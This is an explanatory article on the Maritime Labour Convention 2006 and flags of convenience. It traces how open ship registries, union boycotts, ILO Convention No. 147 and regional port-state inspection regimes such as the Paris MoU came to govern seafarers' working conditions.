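# The Maritime Labour Convention 2006 and port-state enforcement against flags of convenience

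## Why a ship's flag decides which labour law applies

The Maritime Labour Convention, 2006 is an international treaty that sets minimum standards for working and living conditions aboard merchant ships, including pay, hours of rest, food, medical care and sailors' travel home. Governments, shipowners and unions negotiated it at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, and it came into force in August 2013. Most of the duties under it fall on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered and whose law governs life and work on board. But shipowners can choose that country, and many choose one with low fees and few requirements. The treaty therefore also relies on the port state, the country whose port a foreign ship is visiting. Port-state inspectors may board the ship and, if conditions are bad enough, forbid it to sail.

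### How a ship gets a nationality

A merchant ship has to be on some country's register, and registration gives it that country's nationality (British government, *Shipping fleet statistics*, 2026). The main rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982. Under Article 90, every state, coastal or landlocked, has the right to sail ships under its flag. The campaign group Human Rights at Sea (2021) infers that each state has the sovereign right to decide which ships receive its nationality.

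Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It also calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, and governments have argued over what that means since the 1950s. But it does not require the owner or crew to come from the flag state, and Barnes (2015), in *Flag States*, takes the rise of registers open to foreigners as confirmation of this.

Under Article 92 a ship sails under one flag only, and on the high seas only the flag state has jurisdiction over it, apart from a few exceptions such as piracy. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage or a port call, except in the case of "a real transfer of ownership or change of registry", as the article is reprinted in IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions*. An owner who really moves the ship to another register therefore complies with the rule. A ship that uses two flags as convenient can claim neither nationality,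 and other states may treat it as stateless.

Article 94 requires a flag state to keep a register of its ships and to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over them. Its law must cover the master, officers and crew as well as the vessel. The measures it must take for safety at sea include manning, training and labour conditions.

UNCLOS gives other countries little recourse if a flag state neglects its duties. Under Article 94(6), a state with clear grounds to believe that a ship is not properly controlled may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and act "if appropriate". In a 1999 judgment, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated such a report as the only remedy for ineffective control, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (2025).

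### One ship, four countries

A family company in Piraeus might control a bulk carrier that is registered in Liberia, has a crew from the Philippines, and carries iron ore belonging to a Chinese steelmaker. Such arrangements are common. The family raises money where it has its banks, hires sailors through agencies in a country with many trained seafarers and lower wages, and carries whatever cargo the market offers. Since registration depends on neither the owner's nationality nor the crew's, the family can also compare registries and choose a flag.

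Many ships are registered outside their owners' countries. Greek companies own 397 million deadweight tons of shipping (a measure of the weight ships can carry), Chinese companies 377 million and Japanese companies 243 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. None of the three countries has one of the three largest registers. About half of the Japanese-owned tonnage flew Panama's flag in 2023, while Greek owners mostly used Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Malta, according to UNCTAD's *Handbook of Statistics 2023* (2023). The seafarers may also come from a country other than the flag state, which a 1986 UN convention on ship registration, reprinted by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, calls a "labour-supplying country".

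Suppose the cook on the Piraeus company's ship goes unpaid. The Philippines can regulate the agency that recruited the cook, and Greece can regulate a company with offices on its soil, but neither has authority over the ship on the high seas. That authority belongs to Liberia, the flag state, and Article 94 makes Liberia responsible for the crew's conditions.

Courts have tended to follow the flag too. In *Lauritzen v Larsen* (1953), a Danish sailor named Larsen had joined a Danish ship in New York and was injured in Havana harbour. He sued in New York under the Jones Act, the American statute that lets injured seamen claim damages from their employers. The US Supreme Court considered connections such as the place of hiring, the place of the accident and the nationalities of sailor and owner, but it gave the flag the greatest weight and applied Danish law. The flag does not always prevail.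 In *Hellenic Lines v Rhoditis* (1970), the same court applied the Jones Act to a Greek-flagged ship because the man who controlled the company lived in the United States and ran much of the business from there. But a court needs a reason to look past the flag, and a ship with no settled base rarely has strong enough ties to another country to provide that reason.

### What an open registry sells

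An open registry is a ship register that accepts ships whose owners have no real tie to the country. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes such registers as having minimal nationality requirements and says they "offer some benefits to shipowners". Critics call them flags of convenience when owners use them to escape stricter rules or costs. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), an association of unions, keeps a list of these flags, which included 42 countries in 2022 according to SafeSeas' *Flags of convenience*.

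SafeSeas also cites a 1970 British government report whose description of such registers still helps explain what owners gain from them. Foreigners may own the ships, and registering them is easy. The country of registration taxes the ships' income lightly or not at all and lets owners hire foreign crews freely. It is small, so modest charges on a huge tonnage make a real difference to its budget. It has neither the power nor the administrative machinery to enforce rules on the ships, nor the wish to control them.

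The freedom to hire matters most for labour. Wages are one of the larger running costs of a ship, and a traditional maritime country may insist on national officers or on pay under a national union agreement. An owner who leaves its register can recruit wherever wages are lower. Owners can save on pay without breaking the law or keeping crews in squalid conditions, though a weak flag state makes it easier to cut spending on conditions as well. Some owners also want secrecy, and certain open registries require little information about who really owns a ship.

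The registries instead advertise round-the-clock service, predictable pricing and a good record in port inspections, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), a trade magazine's account of the business. Running such a service requires little government involvement. A US company administers Liberia's register under the oversight of the Liberian maritime authority, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026), and its headquarters are in Dulles, Virginia, according to Büeler's *New number one in global ship registry*. allAfrica reports an estimate of about $30 million for Liberia's maritime revenue in 2026. That is less than ten cents per gross ton of the fleet, which fits the 1970 description fairly well.

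The part of that description about power and will is less accurate today. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small state can control a distant fleet if it keeps a few offices in shipping centres, uses reputable classification societies (private bodies that survey ships) and strikes bad ships off the register. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, scores flag states on 19 criteria, including inspection results and ratified treaties. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one potential negative mark in the 2025–26 edition. The chamber represents the registries' customers, so its choice of criteria deserves some suspicion. But the inspection results come from port officials, not owners, and open registers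 are clearly not necessarily lax. Good scores also don't settle the unions' complaint, which is partly about low but legal wages.

These registers now hold much of the world fleet. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports from UNCTAD's annual review that the fleet had 115,655 ships and a capacity of 2.53 billion deadweight tons at the start of 2026. The three largest registers had about 44% of that capacity. The table below gives UNCTAD's figures for January and those of the shipping data firm Clarksons for September, which allAfrica published. The September figures are in gross tons, which measure a ship's size rather than the weight it can carry, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

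| Registry | 1 January 2026, million deadweight tons | 1 September 2026, million gross tons |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 317.4 |
| Panama | 350 | 196.0 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 212.7 |

Estimates of open registries' combined share of the world fleet vary. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025), from the German shipping institute ISL, gives its estimate in the title, whereas Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts more than 70% of tonnage under flags of convenience. The estimates probably differ because they count different things. SafeSeas uses the 70% figure for all ships under a flag foreign to their owner, including some on registers that not everyone would call open.

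### Changing flag

Jurisdictional defection means moving an activity, or only its legal home, to a country with weaker rules. Shipowners can do this with very little effort. Suppose a bulk carrier is registered in a country where owners must pay every sailor the wage in the national union agreement. The owner can remove the ship from that register, enter it in an open registry with no such rule, have the new home port painted on the stern and bring in a cheaper crew. The hull, owner, customers and route stay the same, but the wage rule no longer applies from the next voyage.

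A shipowner can switch to weaker labour law by filing papers, while a factory owner would have to build another factory. Competition between flags can therefore weaken labour standards quickly. Any flag state that raises its demands alone risks losing ships and their fees without improving the sailors' conditions. But changing a ship's flag does not change where its customers are. A ship carrying ore for a German steelworks has to unload at a port within reach of the steelworks, and the country that controls the port has its own powers over the ship.

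### What a port state may demand

A foreign ship in port keeps its nationality but also comes under local law, because the port is part of the country's territory. Barnes explains that the flag state and the port state therefore have jurisdiction at the same time. The port state can enforce its law more easily because it has officers at the port, whereas the flag state needs the port state's consent to enforce its own law there. Even so, port states have long left a foreign ship's internal matters to the flag state, at least in criminal law, and lawyers disagree on whether this is a duty or a courtesy.

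The port state can also decide which ships enter its ports. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a state may regulate access to its ports by virtue of its sovereignty. Article 25(2) of UNCLOS presupposes this power, since it allows a coastal state to act to prevent a breach of the conditions it has set for ships calling at its ports. Arbitrators in a 1958 dispute between Saudi Arabia and the oil company Aramco thought that ports must in principle be open to foreign merchant ships. Most lawyers have not followed them, though they accept that a ship in distress has a claim to shelter and that two countries can promise each other's ships access by treaty. The usual reasoning is that a state which may refuse a ship entry may also set conditions for admitting it.

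Ports apply the 2006 labour convention to ships from countries that never joined it, because a clause in the convention forbids treating such ships more favourably than members' ships. This seems to conflict with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, under which a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it.

On the accepted view, a port state can require foreign ships to meet the convention's standards without placing any new obligation on a flag state that has not joined. If a ship from such a country wants to unload in France, its flag state need not ratify the treaty, change its law or issue a certificate. The requirement falls on the ship and its owner, who can meet it or trade elsewhere. France could impose it without the treaty because the port is French. By joining the convention, France promised the other members to use this existing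 power in an agreed way.

This answer is largely sound in law, but it has two weaknesses. First, much of what an inspector checks took place at sea, where the flag state had exclusive jurisdiction. A filthy cabin or an unpaid wage is still a condition of the ship when it is in port. Rest that a sailor missed in mid-ocean three weeks earlier is harder to describe that way, so a port state has a weaker legal case for imposing a fine than for keeping the ship in port until the crew have rested. Second, X's freedom may mean little in practice. If every large port makes the same demand, X must ensure that its ships comply or see them leave its register. International law distinguishes such pressure from an obligation, but a small government that stands to lose fees may notice little difference.

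Panama came under heavy pressure in 2026. After it removed operators linked to the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison from two ports on the canal, Chinese authorities began to check Panama-flagged ships more closely, allAfrica reports. Detentions, which bar a ship from sailing until its owner fixes serious faults, reached 140 in mainland Chinese ports in May, according to Newsroom Panama's *China Loosens Controls on Panamanian-Flagged Ships* (2026). They fell to 16 in July as the two governments were negotiating a shipping agreement, though the July count only runs to the 23rd. China denies singling out the flag. Its ambassador in Washington attributed the inspections to accidents, including collisions with fishing boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Denies Targeting Panama-Flagged Ships for Increased Inspections*.

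Many owners left Panama's register, which shrank by 15% between the end of 2025 and September, according to the Clarksons figures. By December a Panamanian lawyer put the loss for the year at more than 17%, or about 1,000 ships, in Panamá América's *Registro marítimo panameño cae más de 17% y pierde unas 1,000 naves* (2026). Few of these owners seem to have been seeking laxer rules, since the flags that gained, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, are not obviously laxer. Panama's government attributes the decline to a policy of quality over quantity, while people in the industry blame the Chinese detentions, as Jiménez (2026) reports in *Las detenciones en puertos chinos golpean al registro de naves panameño*. The government's explanation is plausible, because since 2025 it has refused tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. But an age limit cannot explain why some Chinese leasing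 companies have also made leaving Panama's flag a condition of finance for new ships.

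## Open registries and the union boycott, 1920s to 1975

Panama opened its register to foreign-owned ships in 1919. The historian Rodney Carlisle, in *Danzig* (2013), lists its early users as rum-runners, American liners whose owners wanted to serve alcohol during Prohibition, banana carriers, Norwegian whalers and ships running guns to the Spanish Civil War. Oil tankers followed in 1935, when Standard Oil of New Jersey (Esso) moved its 25 remaining tankers from the flag of Danzig, a self-governing city under League of Nations protection where the Nazis had won elections two years earlier. Esso had originally used the Danzig flag to keep the ships from being handed to the Allies as German reparations. Panama collected $151,095 for the transfer, or less than 60 cents per gross ton.

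Liberia's register was an American project. By the late 1940s Panama had gone through riots and coups, and its officials were demanding private payments from ship operators, according to Carlisle's *The "American Century" Implemented* (1980). Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, had formed a company to develop business in Liberia, and in 1948 it set up a register there. Esso's lawyers helped to write the maritime code. A trust company whose vice-president was a former aide to Stettinius ran the programme, according to Marine Link's *Fred T. Lininger Dies* (2007). The first ship, a tanker owned by the Greek magnate Stavros Niarchos, raised the Liberian flag in March 1949. By 1955 Liberia had more tonnage than Panama, according to the Liberian Registry's *Sharing Our Milestones*.

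Flags of convenience grew from 1.2% of the world fleet during the Second World War to 4.5% in 1950 and 18.1% in 1970, according to Koch-Baumgarten's *Trade Union Regime Formation Under the Conditions of Globalization* (1998). The combined fleet of Panama, Liberia, Honduras and Costa Rica grew from 6.5 million gross tons in 1954 to 11 million in 1956, and Liberia had overtaken Britain as the largest register by 1967, according to the hobbyist site Flags Of The World. Time magazine estimated that Americans controlled about 45% of flag-of-convenience ships in 1958 and Greeks another 45%.

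Crew costs explain much of the American interest in open registries. In the 1950s, a US crew cost $29,400 a month, compared with $10,300 for a Nordic crew and about $6,000 for a British crew on a ship of the same size. The US government also protected the open registries, which helped American shipowners without a subsidy from the budget.

### What the ILO found on Panama's ships

In 1948 the ITF threatened to boycott Panama's fleet, accusing owners of using the flag to escape taxes, safety rules and labour standards. Panama denied this and asked the ILO to investigate. A committee of three (a Belgian senator, a Dutch employers' representative and a former British union official) visited about 30 ships in 1949. It visited whichever ships were in port, so the sample was small, but nobody had chosen the ships to make Panama look bad.

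*Conditions in Ships Flying the Panama Flag* (International Labour Office, 1950) reports a committee's findings on Panama's fleet, then the fourth largest in the world, with 741 ships and over three million gross tons. Nearly half the ships whose age the committee could trace were about 30 years old or older. Four of the ships it visited had no bath or shower. On another, 20 men shared one washbasin, which was out of use. Eighteen ships gave no paid leave. Able seamen on sterling pay earned from £15 to £30 a month, when the British basic rate was £20.

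Panama had no regulations on crew accommodation, manning or hours of work at sea, and no procedure for sailors to recover unpaid wages. A sailor with a claim might live in Sweden while the ship's agent was in Panama and the owner in New York, and legal costs could use up most of what the sailor won.

But the committee was also convinced that conditions were good on many Panamanian ships. A shipowners' representative told it that some European owners were complaining about losing sailors to Panama's higher wages. The ITF supplied almost no evidence despite repeated requests. The committee concluded that the flag made it possible to evade labour standards, and that whether this happened depended on the owner or the master. This charge was more careful than the ITF's and harder to answer, because even a well-run ship could be sold to an owner who would evade the standards.

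### The genuine link

The first legal remedy targeted registration. If a ship needed a real connection with its flag state, Panama and Liberia would lose most of their fleets. The ITF pressed for such a rule, European governments supported it, and Article 5 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between ship and state. UNCLOS later adopted the phrase.

By then governments had removed most of what could have made the phrase effective. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft, had considered requiring the owner to be a national of the flag state or a company based there. Barnes says this idea faded because shipowning companies could move so easily between countries and because governments disliked limits on their sovereignty. A later proposal would have let other states refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the link was missing.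 Developing countries opposed it, and it disappeared from the final text. Koch-Baumgarten gives more weight to American resistance. The convention required the link without defining it or attaching a penalty.

In 1960 the International Court of Justice had a chance to give the phrase some legal effect. The case concerned the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the UN agency for shipping, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Under its founding treaty, at least eight of the 14 members of its safety committee "shall be the largest ship-owning nations". When the organisation's assembly first voted in January 1959, Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth among the members by registered tonnage, but the assembly rejected both and gave seats to the countries ranked ninth and tenth. Britain argued that vessels "had really to belong to the countries in question".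 Liberia proposed asking the Court for an advisory opinion, and the assembly agreed.

The International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that the assembly had broken the treaty (*Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, 1960). The judges read "shall be" as leaving no discretion, and "ship-owning" as referring only to registered tonnage. The organisation already used that measure elsewhere, including to set members' contributions, and earlier safety treaties had treated a ship as belonging to the country that registered it. Norway had suggested subtracting foreign-owned ships from each country's total and adding ships that its nationals owned under other flags. The judges thought ownership too hard to trace, and quoted the British delegate, who had called the nationality of shareholders "an unnecessarily complicated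 criterion".

Several states had invoked the genuine link, but the Court found it irrelevant once tonnage had settled who sat on the committee. The Court therefore did not decide whether Liberia's registrations were valid. Its opinion did confirm that a large register gave a country influence over safety rules, whoever owned the ships.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea later settled the question of validity, holding in the *Saiga (No 2)* and *Virginia G* cases that a state may grant nationality to a ship without first showing a genuine link, according to Barnes. On this view, the link exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and other states cannot refuse to recognise a flag because the link is missing. The 1986 UN convention on ship registration was meant to specify how far nationals should take part in owning, managing and crewing ships, but governments worded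 its conditions so loosely that they would bind nobody, and it has never come into force.

The remedy also had practical drawbacks. An owner can satisfy a simple ownership test by forming a company in the flag state. If other countries stopped recognising a ship's flag, its crew would have no flag state, even a negligent one, to hold responsible for their conditions.

### Two boycotts

The ITF's 1948 congress in Oslo condemned transfers to open registries and called a one-week international boycott. Harry Lundeberg, president of the American Seafarers' International Union, said owners changed flag "to beat paying union wages", according to *Ships of Panamanian Registry*, a news report of March 1949. A month later his union pulled out, citing legal problems under the Taft-Hartley Act, an American law that restricts strikes, and the boycott planned for May collapsed.

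Koch-Baumgarten doubts that the law was the real reason. The American union wanted the ships back under the US flag and feared that a boycott would drive them to the cheaper British flag. British sailors had jobs on convenience ships, and their union was reluctant to lose those jobs.

In the early 1950s the ITF turned to collective agreements with individual owners. In 1957 these agreements covered only 57 of 1,420 ships. Owners often broke the terms as soon as the ship left the port where they had signed.

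A second boycott took place from 30 November to 4 December 1958. Unions acted against more than 200 ships, about 12% of the convenience fleet, with 70% of the actions in the United States. The US government did not change its policy. European shipowners and governments, which had sided with the unions, decided that they might want to change flag themselves. Tonnage under flags of convenience fell for a while, partly because Greece loosened its shipping law. The number of union agreements rose from 95 in 1958 to 300 in 1961, partly because owners preferred signing with European unions to facing American wage demands. A boycott could evidently get owners to sign agreements, but it did not return ships to their national registers. The American, British and Greek unions then quarrelled over which of them could represent the crews, and the campaign went quiet for most of the 1960s.

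### How the unions enforce an agreement

The campaign revived in the 1970s, when European sailors were losing jobs to cheaper Asian crews. The ITF added a network of inspectors, which dealt with owners who signed agreements in one port and broke them in the next.

Suppose a Liberian-flagged bulk carrier arrives in Gothenburg. A union inspector goes aboard and asks whether the ship has an agreement that the ITF accepts. If it does, the inspector checks the wage accounts against it. If it doesn't, the inspector asks the owner to sign one and make up any shortfall in past wages. If the owner refuses, the dockers may refuse to unload the cargo. An idle ship earns nothing while its costs continue, so signing is often cheaper. The agreement covers pay, overtime, leave, hours, crew size, sickness and the journey home, and requires the owner to pay into a union welfare fund. An inspector at a later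 port can check that the crew are receiving the agreed wages.

The ITF now has more than 140 inspectors and contacts in over 125 ports, according to its *About the FOC Campaign*. Between 1974 and 1991 the port unions secured $145 million in additional wages, according to Koch-Baumgarten. Eurofound reports that 22 boycotts during one week of action in June 1996 helped produce about 43 agreements. Of 2,200 agreements in the early 1980s, only 250 required a boycott or the threat of one, though the other owners presumably knew that refusing could lead to a boycott. The agreements covered only about 20% of convenience ships in 1990, and some companies kept two sets of books to hide lower pay.

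The union boycott is already a form of port enforcement, carried out by private parties. A ship with a new flag still has to unload where the unions work, and dockers can boycott it without the flag state's consent or a treaty. Because they have no public authority, they can refuse to handle its cargo but cannot order it to stay in port. The standard they impose is a contract that the owner has signed under pressure.

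The dockers' power also depends on national strike law. They usually have no quarrel with their own employer, so a boycott is a sympathy action, which many countries restrict or forbid. During the 1958 boycott a Rotterdam court declined to issue an injunction and the action went ahead, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Flags of Convenience and the Boycott*. American unions fared worse in *McCulloch v Sociedad Nacional* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on union organising did not cover foreign crews on foreign-flagged ships. The Christian Science Monitor's *When Choosing Flags, Many Ship Fleets Seek Lax Rules, Low Wages* describes the Court as upholding the legality of open registries, which overstates a ruling about one labour statute. The campaign's strongholds were the Nordic countries, Australia and Britain, though Britain ceased to be one after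 Margaret Thatcher's government changed its union laws in the 1980s. Owners who wanted to avoid signing a union agreement had good reason to trade elsewhere.

### The case for open registries

Carlisle (2009) notes in *Second Registers* that American owners spoke of "flags of necessity". They argued that a ship crewed at American wages could not compete with European ships, so without a foreign flag it would need a subsidy or would not exist at all. *Small Republics Register Large Fleets of Tankers*, a newspaper article of 1967, put the cost of subsidising the same fleet under the American flag at £150–200 million a year. Lower running costs also make transport cheaper for companies that ship oil, ore and grain, and competition should lead them to pass some of the saving on to their customers.

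A register brings small states money without much investment. Cyprus opened its register to foreigners in 1964, Singapore in 1966 and Malta in 1973, all soon after independence. World Defense Review (2011), a hostile account, put Liberia's income from its register at about $13 million a year.

The strongest argument for open registries is that they let sailors from poor countries compete for jobs that national crewing rules had closed to them. Asian unions called them "flags of need" for this reason. By 1991 about 500,000 people worked on flag-of-convenience ships, 38% of them from the Philippines. Since 1972 the ITF had set its minimum pay by northern European standards, which removed much of the reason to hire an Asian crew. Koch-Baumgarten, who is broadly sympathetic to the ITF's campaign, says it mainly served the unions' existing members.

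The conflict peaked in 1979–80, when unions in Britain boycotted two ships to get an Indian union's agreement replaced with the ITF's more expensive one. India cancelled the new agreements and disciplined the crews. The ITF expelled the Indian union, nearly split over the affair, then readmitted the union and accepted lower rates for Asian crews. The objection clearly had merit, but it concerns the level of the minimum wage and does not justify failing to pay sailors the wage they were promised.

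Defenders also denied that the ships were badly run. A 1954 article from the U.S. Naval Institute cited classification societies' regular surveys of Panamanian vessels. Liberia later began checking its own fleet. *Liberia fights the bad name habit* (Bergerol, 1973) reports that it inspected some 1,500 ships between August 1971 and June 1972 and detained 45. Because Liberia was inspecting ships whose owners paid it for registration, the 3% detention rate cannot show whether the ships were sound or the inspectors were lenient.

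## Ports begin to inspect foreign ships, 1976 to 2005

Port officials earn no registration fees from a foreign ship, so they have less reason than its flag state to overlook its faults. Safety treaties had allowed them to inspect foreign passenger ships since 1933 and cargo ships since 1952, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (1995), but officials were slow to use this power. Through the 1970s, British surveyors had to contact headquarters before taking any action against a foreign ship beyond examining its certificates. The treaties dealt with the safety of the ship, so a crew with bad food and filthy cabins could expect little help from them.

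### Convention No. 147

In October 1976 the ILO's conference in Geneva adopted the *Convention (No. 147) concerning minimum standards in merchant ships* (1976), a treaty on "substandard vessels, particularly those registered under flags of convenience". It came into force in November 1981, a year after ten western European countries with at least a quarter of world tonnage between them had ratified it. Liberia, which had a large open registry, ratified it that July.

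The ILO had been adopting conventions for seafarers since 1920, but each one bound only the countries that ratified it. Convention No. 147 listed older conventions on eleven subjects in an appendix. The subjects include minimum age, food, crew accommodation, employment contracts, repatriation and the right to join a union. A country that ratifies No. 147 must make its law "substantially equivalent" to the conventions in the appendix, even if it never ratified them separately. It must also control the ships on its register, inspect them and investigate serious accidents. The phrase "substantially equivalent" gives a flag state some discretion over how it meets the standards, and the appendix includes no convention on wages.

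Article 4 sets out what a port state may do about conditions on a foreign ship. If the cook on a Liberian-flagged ship in Rotterdam complains to the Dutch authorities about conditions on board, the Netherlands "may prepare a report" to the Liberian government, with a copy to the ILO. It may also "take measures necessary to rectify any conditions on board" that are "clearly hazardous to safety or health", but it must then immediately notify Liberia's nearest representative and must not "unreasonably detain or delay the ship". A port state may therefore report any breach of the standards to the flag state, but it can intervene only against a clear hazard, so the Dutch could only report a complaint about unpaid wages.

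Under Convention No. 147, a complaint may come from the crew, a union, or anyone else with an interest in the ship's safety. Payoyo (1993), in *ILO Convention No. 147, Port State Control, and the Human Element*, credits the convention with pioneering this formal role for private parties in maritime enforcement. It allowed the ITF's inspectors to take a case to officials with the legal power to hold a ship.

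Article 4 of Convention No. 147 applies to any ship that calls at a member's port, and it does not require the flag state to have ratified the convention. The international ports' association, IAPH, agrees that a port may detain a ship even if its flag state is not bound by the convention. But the word "may" leaves the decision to the port state, so a government could ratify No. 147 and never send anyone aboard a foreign ship.

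### The Amoco Cadiz and the Paris memorandum

On 2 March 1978 eight countries agreed in The Hague to enforce the new convention together. The Dutch government had proposed the arrangement, and Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Norway, Sweden and Britain joined it. The agreement dealt mainly with living and working conditions. Payoyo doubts that the eight could use the powers in Article 4, because the convention was not yet in force.

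Two weeks later, on 16 March, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany after its steering gear failed. The ship broke into three parts and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a German government account of port inspection, also cites poor monitoring of the ship's technical condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management as causes. An inspection of the cabins and galley would probably not have found the steering fault. European politicians and the public now wanted inspections to cover ship safety and pollution as well.

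The European Commission began drafting a directive on port state control. In December 1980 ministers meeting in Paris chose instead an agreement among national maritime authorities, based on the draft directive and the Hague text. Fourteen authorities signed the Paris *Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* in January 1982, and it took effect that July. It covered seven treaties and protocols on safety, pollution, training, collisions and labour. The last one listed was Convention No. 147, which had been the reason for the Hague agreement.

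The memorandum committed each authority to use the powers over ships it already had under treaties its own country had ratified, but it created no new powers. Each authority undertook to inspect, within three years, a number of ships equal to 25% of the individual foreign ships entering its ports annually. Payoyo calls this mandatory port state control, in contrast with the optional kind in Article 4.

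An inspection began with the ship's certificates. If these were missing or invalid, or if the surveyor had "clear grounds" to think the ship fell short, a more detailed inspection followed. A report from another authority or a complaint from a sailor could provide such grounds. When the surveyor found a clear hazard to safety, health or the environment, the authority had to make sure the owner removed it before the ship sailed, and to detain the ship if necessary. If the port had no suitable repair yard, the authority could let the ship go to another port, subject to conditions.

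Payoyo reports that the authorities detained about 3,800 ships in the first ten years, which cost owners roughly $115 million. That is about $30,000 a ship, not counting the replacement of defective equipment. For a company trying to save money on maintenance, the delay alone was a meaningful but not ruinous penalty.

### Why ports inspect together

A strict port acting alone may lose traffic to its neighbour. Rotterdam and Antwerp are close enough to serve many of the same customers. If Rotterdam detains rusty bulk carriers and Antwerp lets them unload, some owners will send their worst ships to Antwerp. Rotterdam loses port fees and work for its dockers, while the same ships still sail along the Dutch coast. Antwerp faces the same choice, so each port has a reason to wait for the other. The Paris signatories recognised this problem in the memorandum's preamble, which mentions "the need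 to avoid distorting competition between ports".

Ports compete for ships much as flag states do, but cargo still has to land near its buyer. A few neighbouring countries can therefore leave a shipowner with few alternative ports by agreeing on inspections.

Coordination also lets countries cover more ships with the same number of inspections. If a ship calls in four countries and each inspects a quarter of its visitors at random, the chance that at least one inspects the ship is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. In practice, the authorities shared their results through a computer system and tried to avoid ships that another member had inspected in the previous six months, unless there were clear grounds for another inspection. This spared well-run ships an inspection in every port. The shared records also allowed comparisons between flags, and the Paris MoU later published lists that rank flags by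 their detention records.

A port could meet the 25% target with quick, lenient inspections. The authorities set up a committee to harmonise their procedures and hold seminars for surveyors, which may have helped but could not make every surveyor equally strict. An owner could also still move a bad ship to another part of the world.

Other regions gradually followed. The IMO encouraged regional cooperation in a 1991 resolution, and Asia-Pacific authorities had their own agreement, the Tokyo MOU, by 1993, according to Ntovas's *Maritime Labour Standards and the principle of ‘no more favourable treatment’* (2018). There are now nine such agreements, including those of Paris and Tokyo. The other seven cover Latin America, the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea and the Gulf. All of them build on the Paris text but differ in their procedures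 and in how they choose ships, according to *The impact of the Maritime Labor Convention* (Fotteler, Bygvraa and Jensen, 2020). The United States runs its own inspections through the Coast Guard. The Paris group has grown to 27 authorities, including Canada's and Russia's, though Russia is currently suspended, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*.

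### The rule against favouring outsiders

If ports enforce a treaty on ship standards only against the ships of member countries, an owner can escape the checks by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty, and each country that joins puts its own fleet at a disadvantage. The rule of no more favourable treatment removes the advantage of staying out by making ports apply the same requirements to ships from non-member countries.

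The rule first appeared in Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. In 1978 governments repeated it in Article II(3) of the protocol to SOLAS, the main safety convention, and in Article X(5) of STCW, the convention on seafarers' training and certificates. IMO's *Procedures for Port State Control* (1995) lists these three provisions. Ntovas traces the rule to Article 3 of two later treaties, on toxic hull paints (2001) and ballast water (2004).

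Convention No. 147 has no such clause. Its Article 4 permits a port state to act against a ship from a state that has not ratified the convention, but does not require equal treatment. In section 2.4 of their memorandum, the Paris authorities promised to apply the equal-treatment rule to every treaty on their list. The rule therefore applied to labour standards in Europe from 1982, through an administrative agreement, more than two decades before an ILO convention on seafarers' conditions included it.

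The rule could leave ships from countries outside a safety treaty worse off than members' ships. Non-member ships do not carry the certificates that normally serve as first evidence of good condition. The 1982 memorandum required a detailed inspection of these ships, while a member's ship with valid papers might get only a short visit. The surveyor judged whether the non-member ship's condition was compatible with the treaty's aims, and could restrict the ship if it was not. An owner who wanted quick port calls therefore had a reason to prefer the flag of a treaty member.

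Lawyers still disagree about whether the rule gives ports a duty or a discretion. Ntovas points out that some treaties provide for members to apply their requirements to ships from non-member states "as may be necessary", which could mean either. IMO material on the rule describes an obligation, while an ILO document on the 2006 convention says only that such ships "may be subject to inspection". The disagreement matters most where inspectors are few, because a port that regards the rule as discretionary can inspect other ships instead.

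### What the first inspections found

Payoyo used the Paris MoU's annual reports for 1982 to 1992 to calculate the share of recorded deficiencies that concerned Convention No. 147. The count included crew certificates, accommodation, food and catering, working spaces and accident prevention, which together averaged 8.12% of all deficiencies. Life-saving equipment accounted for about 27%, and fire-fighting equipment for another 17%.

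Even 8% overstates labour's share, because some of these items overlap with safety treaties. An officer without a valid certificate, for example, is also a danger to the ship. The low share is also little evidence of how well owners treated their crews, since surveyors record only what they look for. Payoyo could find no deficiencies for employment contracts or collective bargaining in the reports because surveyors did not inspect those subjects.

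The average number of deficiencies of all kinds found per inspection rose from 1.28 in 1985 to 1.84 in 1992. Payoyo takes this as a sign that inspectors were identifying more substandard ships. But the rise could have come from worsening ships, more thorough inspections or better targeting, so the figures are a poor measure of whether inspection was improving the fleet.

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, came closer to measuring an effect because it followed ships from one inspection to the next. It used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. A ship's age, type and flag helped predict how many deficiencies inspectors reported. In 874 cases of repeated inspection, inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies than at the previous inspection.

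The fall is large, and inspection probably caused part of it. Inspectors order owners to fix the faults they find, and owners know that another inspector may check. If inspection had been a formality, the same faults would probably have kept reappearing.

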